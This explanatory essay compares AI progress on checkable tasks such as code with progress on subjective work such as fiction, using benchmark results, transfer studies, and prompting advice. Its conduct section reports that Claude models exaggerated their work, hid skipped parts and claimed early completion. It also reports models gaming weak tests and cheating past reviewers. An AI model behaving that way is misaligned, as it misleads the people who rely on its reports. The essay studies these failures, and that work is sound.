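Karpathy had a similar experience with microGPT, his attempt to write the simplest possible code for training a language model. He repeatedly asked models to simplify the code further, and they couldn't. This task is at least partly checkable, since a program can test whether shortened code still works and measure its length. Karpathy suspects that training either doesn't reward elegance or doesn't reward it well enough. He sees no fundamental obstacle to changing that, and thinks a group of model judges could produce reasonable results even for writing. He now treats checkability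 as a matter of how hard a check is to build, so developers' priorities may explain more of the gap.

Enormous numbers of novels and stories have been published, so a shortage of raw text is unlikely to explain models' weak fiction. Records of how fiction was revised are more useful, but they may be scarce. Programming projects often preserve a bug report, the fix and the tests together, while a published novel rarely comes with its rejected drafts and an editor's reasons for changing them.

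If economic value matters in its own right, models should improve at well-paid work even when people have to judge it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three benchmarks that allow a rough test:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Judge | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | experts, who compare the result with a professional's | 7 hours | 74% |
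| APEX-Agents | investment banking, consulting and corporate law | a model, which checks facts against a rubric | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | mostly multimedia projects | people, who compare the result with a professional's | 29 hours | 4% |

Models did best on GDPval, where experts have to judge the work, and worse on APEX-Agents, where a model can check it. The 74% on GDPval, which includes ties, came from GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of the model whose prose Altman had just apologised for. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.2 for professional work such as spreadsheets and presentations, so the result fits an explanation based on the company's priorities better than one based on checkability. But APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and the three scores don't measure the same thing. The comparison shows that work judged by people can improve quickly, but checkability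 may still matter.

### Standards: when pass or fail hides progress

People may also underestimate progress because they ask only whether a result is good enough to use. If each new model writes better stories than the last, but editors would still reject them all, the acceptance rate stays at zero.

In an experiment published in August 2026, a researcher gave each of 12 OpenAI models, released over several years, the same programming task three times. The task was to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows. One program argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees only six pixels of the image. The programs choose which pixels to reveal by searching through possible continuations of the game.

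The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 strayed from the task almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could define a network that recognises digits, but failed at other parts, such as training it on six pixels or making the debaters play sensibly. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as placeholders. One of o1's three attempts contained a real search and debate. The programs from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

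A pass-or-fail verdict would show almost nothing until GPT-5 and then a sudden jump. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability r, it meets all of them with probability r^14:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
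| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to check in 2023. Early attempts were so far from correct that a check could hardly have told them apart. Once models wrote partial programs, checking the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. This matters for training because, in GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Some tasks may therefore look uncheckable only because models are still bad at them.

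The experiment covers one task, which was always checkable in principle because a program either follows the debate's rules or doesn't. Fiction has no comparable list of requirements that don't depend on taste. Pass-or-fail grading also can't explain why coding improved first, since coding benchmarks are mostly pass or fail too. This explanation accounts for the gap only if readers hold stories to a higher standard than the tests used for programs. That is plausible, since maintainers reject a good deal of code that passes its tests.

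### Creative successes in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include product design, architecture, video, audio, games and data analysis. Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share that passes is the automation rate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first tried to grade the projects against detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

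The best of the six agents in the original paper succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and the worst succeeded on two. The successes were mostly creative. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, added music to voice-overs, and designed advertisements and logos. They also did well on some reports, data retrieval and interactive charts.

This seems to contradict the idea that AI does best where a program can check the result, but the evidence is weak. The main results give one overall rate for each agent, not rates by category. Brand and Burnham point out that evaluators had to be able to judge the work by looking or listening, so the benchmark favours multimedia projects, and it leaves out back-end programming. If 80% of the projects were creative and agents succeeded equally often at every kind of project, 80% of the successes would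 be creative.

Some creative tasks can also be checked automatically. A developer who mixes a song from separate recordings, for example, can measure how well a program recovers the voice from the mix. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists separate models for generating images, speech and video among the agents' tools, so a good logo may reflect the image generator's ability more than the language model's.

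The failures weren't all hard to check, either. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, but 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and some results had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, an error a program could have caught at once. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to verify and correct their own work.

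The Index also shows how a pass mark can hide differences. Each agent had between two and six successes, so chance could explain much of the difference between their automation rates. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had people compare pairs of AI results and converted the outcomes to Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The agents scored between 411 and 509, against 1,000 for the human professionals. At those scores, the top agent would beat the bottom one in about 64% of comparisons. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, even though nearly all of their work would have been rejected.

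The automation rate has since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better harnesses and larger budgets account for some of the rise, but models have clearly improved at work that people have to judge.

This progress happened without a reliable automatic check for the finished work. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge and set its pass mark so that its pass rate on earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The model judge still ranked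 the models in nearly the same order as people did, so a developer might be able to use such a judge to compare attempts, though not to confirm that one is good enough.

In the July results, the success rate did not fall as the time a professional had needed increased, so a project's length doesn't explain whether models succeed. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A program can compare a transcription with a known score, so this may be another checkable skill that has lagged. It is unclear whether the cause is neglect or models' poor handling of sound.

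### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. Some comparisons would separate them better:

| Observation | How it would help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from equal effort on a checkable and a subjective skill | Similar gains would favour priorities; a larger gain on the checkable skill would favour checkability | None from the large companies, which don't report their effort by skill |
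| A checkable skill before and after developers work on it | A late jump would show that checkability is not enough | Chess, on Karpathy's account |
| Tested and untested qualities of the same code | Weaker untested qualities would favour checkability, since both belong to the same product | METR's reviews by maintainers, though companies may also give priority to whatever tests measure |
| The same readers' graded ratings of stories from successive models | Steady improvement would suggest that a high bar has hidden progress | NC-Bench's scores, which are a weak substitute |
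| Remote Labor Index success rates by category | High rates on creative projects, after allowing for their number, would count against checkability | Descriptions of the successes, without rates |

A research group could make the first comparison on a small scale by training one copy of an open model on code and another on stories, with the same budget. Experts in each field would then compare each trained copy's work with the original model's, so both gains would be measured in the same unit, the share of comparisons won. The budget would have to include the story judge, because a large part of the advantage of checkable tasks may be that checking them takes so few resources.

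## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

If training on mathematics and code also made models better writers, it would matter much less that nobody can build an automatic check for stories. Researchers call this effect transfer, and they test for it by training a model on one kind of task and evaluating it on others. Karpathy doubts that developers can depend on transfer.

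Training on checkable tasks can change a model's ability on other tasks, such as how well it works through a long argument, and its conduct, such as whether it follows instructions or admits that a job is unfinished. The evidence about ability is much better than the evidence about conduct.

### What training on mathematics does elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. One copy learned by RLVR, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by imitation, copying correct solutions that a larger Qwen model had written. Fifteen months later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and the same source of problems. The scores are in per cent:

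| Test | Huan: before | Huan: RLVR | Huan: imitation | Cheng: before | Cheng: RLVR | Cheng: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
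| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |

In both studies, RLVR on mathematics improved science, programming and planning. Imitation improved science and planning but damaged programming and instruction-following.

The planning scores show how easily a study can overstate transfer. The same base model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so most of that difference must come from how the two groups ran the test. The gain from RLVR was 55 points when measured from the lower score, but only 12 when measured from the higher one.

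The losses may also be overstated. HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, requires a yes or no answer. Cheng and colleagues' imitation-trained copy scored 0.0% on it, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had stopped answering in the required form. That is a problem for users, but it doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge.

Transfer also depends on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same maths training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, its programming score hardly changed and its science score fell by about two points. On a test of calling software tools correctly, Gemma's score rose from 43.3% to 52.6% after RLVR, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

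Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 released models with the versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points on the kinds of task used in training and lowered it by an average of 3.2 points on others. A few large changes strongly affect these averages, but only six of the 18 improved outside their training domains.

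The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on maths also helped with code, but training on either one lowered scores on a group of medical, legal, financial and fact-checking tests. None of the three single-domain models made a statistically significant gain overall in the domains it wasn't trained on. When the researchers repeated the maths training with a small Llama model, that model did make a significant gain, of 1.4 points.

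One likely reason these results differ from those of Huan and colleagues is that Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which left less for reinforcement learning to bring out. A raw base model can improve on many tests at once just by learning to work through a question and finish its answer.

Training on one checkable task can harm performance even on another checkable task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments. After training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, an agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell by 56.4%. It fell by only 11.2% if the agent had first imitated examples that included the shop.

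### Why reinforcement learning and imitation gave different results

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it on text that someone else wrote, which may differ from the model's usual output in many ways unrelated to correctness.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) demonstrated the effect in *RL's Razor* with a small network that recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and accepted any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. A network that already answered "4" for a picture of a 4 could keep doing so under reinforcement learning. With imitation, the training label for that picture might be "2", so the network had to change more to match it and lost more of its ability to recognise clothing.

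The further training moved the model from its starting point on the new task, the more it generally forgot. This distance, measured by KL divergence as in Gao and colleagues' work, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in experiments with a language model. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the least change, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training examples pull the model from its existing behaviour.

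Huan and colleagues saw the same difference in the models' word choices. They asked each model for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. In the RLVR model's answer, 14 tokens were not the base model's top choice, including "formally" and the brackets themselves. The imitation model's answer had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", a habit the model had copied from solutions to hard maths problems.

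Two papers from 2026 argue that these comparisons were unfair to imitation training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance outside mathematics often falls early in imitation training and then recovers. After one pass through about 20,000 solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had risen from 64.2% before training to 68.9%, and its programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes, so they may have measured the results of imitation training near their lowest point.

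In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at every question, while imitation uses one correct solution. The other paper, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, and imitation did as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests of general reasoning. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

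With the best mixture of examples, imitation did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from a model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. The result shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have skipped that step.

### Why the same training helps some tasks and hurts others

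Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies across 16 attempts. After RLVR on mathematics, it used binary search all 16 times. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Their mathematical model predicts how such a shift spreads to a new task. With a single training problem, it simplifies to:

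new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (growth during training)^c

The growth is the factor by which training multiplied the strategy's probability on the training problem. The exponent c measures how similarly the model represents the two tasks, and if c is 0, nothing transfers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can either keep working and check its answer, or answer at once and stop. Training on a maths problem raises the probability that it checks from 50% to 90%. On a new task where that probability starts at 30%, it rises to about 56% if c is 0.5. The similarity between the tasks determines how much of the change transfers, but whether the change helps depends on what the new task rewards. It helps if the task rewards checking and hurts if it rewards a quick answer.

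The formula makes strong simplifying assumptions, and Cheng and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with it. But it explains why success in mathematics is a poor predictor of results on tasks that need a different approach.

### What carries over to writing

Most transfer studies test science, code and planning, because those have answer keys. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, included open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times on 5,000 prompts and varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The web questions cover many subjects but have known answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the reply to another model's:

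| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | check by a small model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
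| Conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers produced 45% of the improvement that training on conversation produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. The gains levelled off with more checked questions. Another model with the same base, trained on 46 times as many, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the maths-trained model. Further improvement required both open-ended prompts and a reward that covered more than the final answer.

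In the other direction, training on conversation improved code about as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model never saw a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. Alternatively, any sensible training may bring out a base model's basic skills, in which case these gains would be smaller in a model that had already been through post-training.

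A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models it compared in a similar order. The advantage on Arena-Hard also remained after correcting for length and formatting. Neither benchmark tests fiction writing.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested models on a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. They report that models trained on mathematics write poorly, scoring 40.1 to 68.4, while four models they trained on real users' requests with a reward model scored 65.7 to 84.3.

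One of the maths-trained models, SimpleRL-Zoo, looks better when compared with its own base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 53.2, while the base model scored 39.1 or 36.7, depending on the prompt, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 49.8. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model directly with their reward model, it reached 54.0, hardly better than the maths-trained one. Training the base model only to imitate example answers that included reasoning raised its score to 69.5, and further training with the reward model then lowered it to 65.7. These models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but nothing here suggests that RLVR on mathematics made the base model a worse writer.

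Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering, which RLVR strengthens, helps with writing. They trained pairs of models with the same reward model and let only one model in each pair reason first. On creative writing, the model that reasoned scored 0.7 to 4.8 points higher in five of the six pairs and 3.3 points lower in the sixth. Reasoning first seems to help a little when the reward also covers the writing. Deshpande and colleagues' Codenames experiment rewarded only the game, and it too produced small gains in creativity at best.

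Ren and colleagues found that different parts of a maths solution carry over to different tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on complete solutions and another on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed, so that it saw only the tidy explanation at the end:

| Test | Before | With the reasoning | Without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, per cent | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 |
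| LiveCodeBench, per cent | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 |
| IFEval, per cent | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval, reward model's score | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 |

The long reasoning produced most of the gain in mathematics and code. The short explanations alone worked better for following instructions and answering open-ended requests, as they did with the two other models in this comparison. A developer who wants better prose may therefore gain more from well-written examples than from difficult ones, even if every example is about mathematics.

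### Whether conduct carries over

Training a model on mathematics can change how it behaves in situations the training didn't include. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a user asked for five facts about axolotls and the model had to request them from a software tool. The base model made one correct request. The maths-trained model made the same request, then carried on as if the conversation were continuing and repeated it, which the test counted as a failure. It could still use the tool, but it no longer stopped at the right moment.

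Safety can suffer in the same way. On WildGuardTest, which measures whether models refuse when they should, the score of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model fell from 74.0% to 66.3% after RLVR on mathematics and to 24.5% after imitation training. Ren and colleagues also found that imitation training weakened safety, much more so when the examples included long reasoning. The trained model's reasoning would justify answering a harmful request, for example on the grounds that the answer was "for educational purposes". Looking for a way through a difficult problem is useful in mathematics, but here the model applied the same habit to getting around a refusal.

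Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that when he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they had stopped early. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program, and much less on ordinary software engineering.

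In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment. The model often skipped substantial parts of such work without mentioning it in its report, and these tended to be the harder parts, where failure would have been most visible. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. He also found that models often barely seemed to try on conceptual work and writing.

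Greenblatt's account is the testimony of an experienced user, and he gives no rates for the problems. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, which he says makes the problems more common and more visible. His hard-to-check tasks also tended to be larger and more difficult, so we can't tell which of these properties causes the behaviour. He concedes that some failures may come from a lack of ability. He had the impression from Anthropic's own reports that the two models were very well aligned, and he attributes part of the difference from his own experience to his unusual way of using the models.

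He thinks models behave this way because developers also train them on tasks that are hard to check, using graders that reward work for looking complete. If he is right, models learned the behavior from bad checks on those tasks, much as they learn to game weak tests in programming, and it did not carry over from checkable tasks. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model only against accurate checks and another partly against graders that are easy to fool, then comparing how honestly each reports unfinished work.

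The post is also about models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally challenging for the models of the time. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work is about as hard as doing it.

### Using trained tasks to estimate hidden ability

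If transfer is incomplete, a model may be able to do much better on messy tasks than it does now. Its performance on the tasks it was trained on arguably gives a rough limit on how much better, because developers have already worked hard to bring out its ability there. A cautious estimate would assume that, with better elicitation, the model could do equally well on messy tasks of similar difficulty.

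Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks that take a professional one day, but only 30% of day-long tasks in running a business. The argument then puts the elicitation gap in business tasks at no more than about 50 points. (These figures are invented too.)

For this to work, three things have to be true:

- Training has brought out most of the model's ability on the trained tasks.
- The model isn't naturally better at the messy tasks than at the trained ones.
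- We can compare the difficulty of the two kinds of task.

The evidence is mixed on whether training has brought out most of the ability. METR gained little from extra work on GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training. But Yue and colleagues found that 256 attempts still solved far more problems than one attempt from a trained model, and changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The estimate makes more sense if it assumes the same harness and amount of computation. Someone willing to use much more computation could exceed it.

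The assumption that models have no special talent for messy work is harder to defend. Models have read an enormous amount of ordinary prose, and in February 2026 they did far better on GDPval, which experts judge, than on APEX-Agents, which a model can check. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to assume that models can do no better on other tasks than on checkable ones.

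For fiction, the weakest step in the argument is comparing difficulty. We can match business tasks to programming tasks by how long they take a professional. A short story might also take a writer a day, but there is no agreed pass mark for stories, so an 80% success rate has no clear meaning. The argument can give a rough estimate for messy work with a recognisable outcome, such as running a shop at a profit, but it is almost no use to a novelist.

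Even where it applies, the estimate is only an upper limit. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and judged that many of Claude's mistakes very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and suitable business tools. This suggests that better prompts and tools would have improved Claude's shopkeeping, but not that they would have made it as good at shopkeeping as it was at programming.

### From easy checks to work that is hard to supervise

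Developers can also train a model on tasks that are easy to check and rely on what it has learned for tasks that are hard to check. In an extreme version of this approach, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a simple game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%, but its IFEval score fell by about three points. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned procedures such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

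The starting model again made a large difference. With the same training, the older InternLM2.5-20B improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tend to copy the length of the reasoning without the procedures that make it useful.

The harder tests in this experiment had answer keys, so the researchers could see where the training had carried over. Much research has no answer key. Greenblatt is particularly concerned about AI safety research, which he expects people to hand over largely to AI systems once those systems are capable enough. He argues that companies will fix the faults their customers notice, but that safety research gives weaker feedback and companies have less commercial reason to improve it. Models might then improve faster at producing convincing research than at doing research well.

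Having a second model review the work helps. Greenblatt found that these reviews were reasonably accurate in straightforward cases but less reliable on very difficult tasks. On those tasks, the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, and its verdict could be a poor measure of actual progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated looked better despite achieving less.

Under the formula from *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten attempts does no better than picking one at random if the reviewer's scores have no correlation with true quality. If cheating makes bad work look good often enough to push the correlation down to −0.2, the chosen attempt is on average about 0.31 standard deviations worse than a random one.

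Redwood Research reports that reviewers are much more likely to catch cheating when they are told what kind to look for. But whoever writes their instructions has to know in advance how the work might go wrong, and when the research question is new, knowing this may be nearly as hard as checking the work.

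## How users can decide when and how to tune a prompt

A user who wants a product announcement knows things that training could not have taught the model, such as what the product costs, who will read the text and how the company's earlier announcements sounded. Much of the popular advice on prompting is instead about polite wording, expert roles and instructions to think step by step. In experiments, these techniques have made little difference to models that already reason before answering, whereas stating a requirement has often made a large difference.

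### Wording, reasoning and roles

A change of wording can look very effective on one question but make little difference across many. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On a few questions, one wording beat the other by more than 60 percentage points, but the better wording varied by question, and the two did about equally well over the whole set. Someone who tried both on only one question could easily adopt a phrase that lowers the success rate on the next.

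Asking for step-by-step reasoning used to bring large gains in mathematics. The measured gain now depends on what it is compared with, because many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max on 398 competition problems with its built-in reasoning switched off. "Let's think step by step" added 16.0 points compared with answers the researchers cut short after a few words. It added only 2.7 points compared with asking for the result alone with no working shown, because the model still answered 79% of those requests at length.

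Ordinary users don't forbid a model to show its working. When Ariel and colleagues left out the instruction forbidding it, 29 open models gave long answers to almost every grade-school maths question. So the gain over a plain request is probably even smaller than 2.7 points for a model like Qwen4-Max.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, measured both prompting techniques and reasoning settings on ten sets of multiple-choice questions:

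| Change | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Five prompts that ask for reasoning, built-in reasoning off | +3.9 to +4.7 |
| Any of the techniques tested, built-in reasoning on | 0.5 or less either way |
| Switching built-in reasoning on, GPT-5.4 | +12.7 |
| Switching built-in reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.1 |
| Allowing eight times as much reasoning | +0.5 to +2.1 |

The rows cover different models, and multiple-choice questions don't measure writing style. But for a hard question with a right answer, a user should change the reasoning setting before changing the prompt's wording.

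Expert roles mainly change the style of an answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without a role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert role raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.72. The overall average hardly changed. Roles chosen to fit each question helped very slightly when the user wanted advice, and hurt when the user wanted an explanation. These results come from a small, old model, and another model scored the answers, but *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) also concludes that the effects of personas vary and are "not reliably beneficial".

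### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models met each of 60 requirements that a developer might have for product descriptions, travel advice or explanations of code, both when the prompt stated the requirement and when it didn't. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by an average of 22.6%.

Models met some types of unstated requirements far more reliably than others. Overall, they met 41.1% of unstated requirements in more than 98% of answers. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as a weather warning that only some trips need. When Yang and colleagues took requirements from developers' existing prompts, they found that models met 65.2% of them without being asked. Users therefore gain most by stating exceptions and special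 cases, and can often leave out ordinary good practice.

Stating every requirement can make a model follow each one less reliably. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when the prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed them only 85.0% of the time. Some of the requirements conflicted, and the model overlooked others. Newer models follow long specifications much better, so the drop is probably smaller now.

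An experiment with image generators shows how much describing the goal can add. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which 1,893 people in December 2023 tried to reproduce a target picture with either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 got modestly closer to the target on average and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

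For another group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which erased 58% of the benefit. GPT-4 was never shown the target picture and often added details unrelated to it.

AI companies have since shortened the prompts in their coding products. This is consistent with the image experiment, because the companies mostly removed instructions about how the model should work, while the DALL-E users added descriptions of what they wanted.

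### A procedure

Together, these results suggest the following order of work:

1. Make a plain request with reasoning switched on, and note what is wrong with the result.
2. List what the result has to satisfy. Separate what a program or a list of facts can settle from what somebody has to judge.
3. For the checkable part, supply the check, such as the tests, the word limit or the correct figures. Remove instructions about how to work unless the result gets worse without them.
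4. For the subjective part, state the audience and the purpose, and add examples or a reference.
5. Run the checks and read the result. Change the prompt only to correct a fault that keeps coming back.

Explaining the purpose of an instruction helps the model handle cases the user didn't foresee. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against ellipses. If the prompt explains that a speech program will read the text aloud, the model can also avoid other things the program can't pronounce. Anthropic also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague couldn't follow it, the model will probably struggle too.

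Examples should resemble the real task but differ from one another, or the model may copy an accidental feature they share. Examples are better for showing a model what voice or format to use than how to do a task. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five sample maths questions with answers but no working almost stopped models from writing out their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Anthropic reports that examples of how to use a tool also constrain its newest models.

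Sometimes users can recognise what they want but not describe it. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) recommends asking the model for several very different versions and reacting to them, having it interview the user one question at a time, or pointing it to existing work. These methods depend on the user recognising a good result. The guide's author, Thariq Shihipar, tried to choose among several colour treatments for a video, but he didn't know what good colour grading looked like and had to ask Claude to explain it first.

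### A product announcement

Suppose a company wants to tell customers that its note-taking app now works without an internet connection. The email may have at most 120 words, it must get five facts right, and it should sound like the company's earlier emails. A first attempt at a prompt might read:

> You are a world-class copywriter. Think step by step and write an exciting, engaging announcement of our new offline mode. Keep it short and avoid clichés.

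This prompt contains almost nothing that the model couldn't have guessed. Splitting the task shows what is missing:

| Requirement | Who or what can judge it | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | a word counter | the limit |
| No exclamation marks | a text search | the rule |
| Five correct facts, and no invented ones | a person or a second model with the list | the list |
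| Right for its readers | the user | who they are and why they would care |
| Sounds like the company | the user or a colleague | two earlier emails |

The revised prompt might read:

> Write an email announcing offline mode to people who already use our app. Many of them have complained that they can't open their notes on trains and planes. We want them to install the update before their next trip.
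>
> Use these facts and add no others: offline mode arrives on 12 March; it works on iPhone and Android but not in a web browser; the price stays at $4 a month; notes sync when the phone reconnects.
>
> Use at most 120 words and no exclamation marks. Match the voice of the two emails below, but not their structure. Give me three versions that open differently.

The prompt no longer includes the role, the instruction to think or the request for excitement. If a later draft is flat, the user can restore one of them and see whether it helps.

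Suppose the three versions have 112, 118 and 131 words. The user can send the third back with its word count, without rewording the prompt. The first version promises that customers will "never lose a note again", which isn't among the five facts. A word counter would miss this, but someone comparing the email with the list would catch it. The user likes the opening of the second version and the last line of the first, and joins them by hand.

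Someone writing a single email can stop there. A company that sends one every week could save the prompt, the sample emails and the checks, and replace only the facts, the audience and the purpose each time. Because it would reuse the prompt, it would have a reason to test whether another one works better.

### Testing a style prompt blind

Users who know which prompt produced a draft may favour the one they have just spent an hour writing. A blind comparison avoids this:

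1. Collect 30 real requests, such as the facts behind 30 past announcements.
2. Run each request once with the old prompt and once with the new one.
3. Have a colleague or a short script remove the labels and shuffle the order within each pair.
4. Pick the better draft in every pair, and only then look at the labels.

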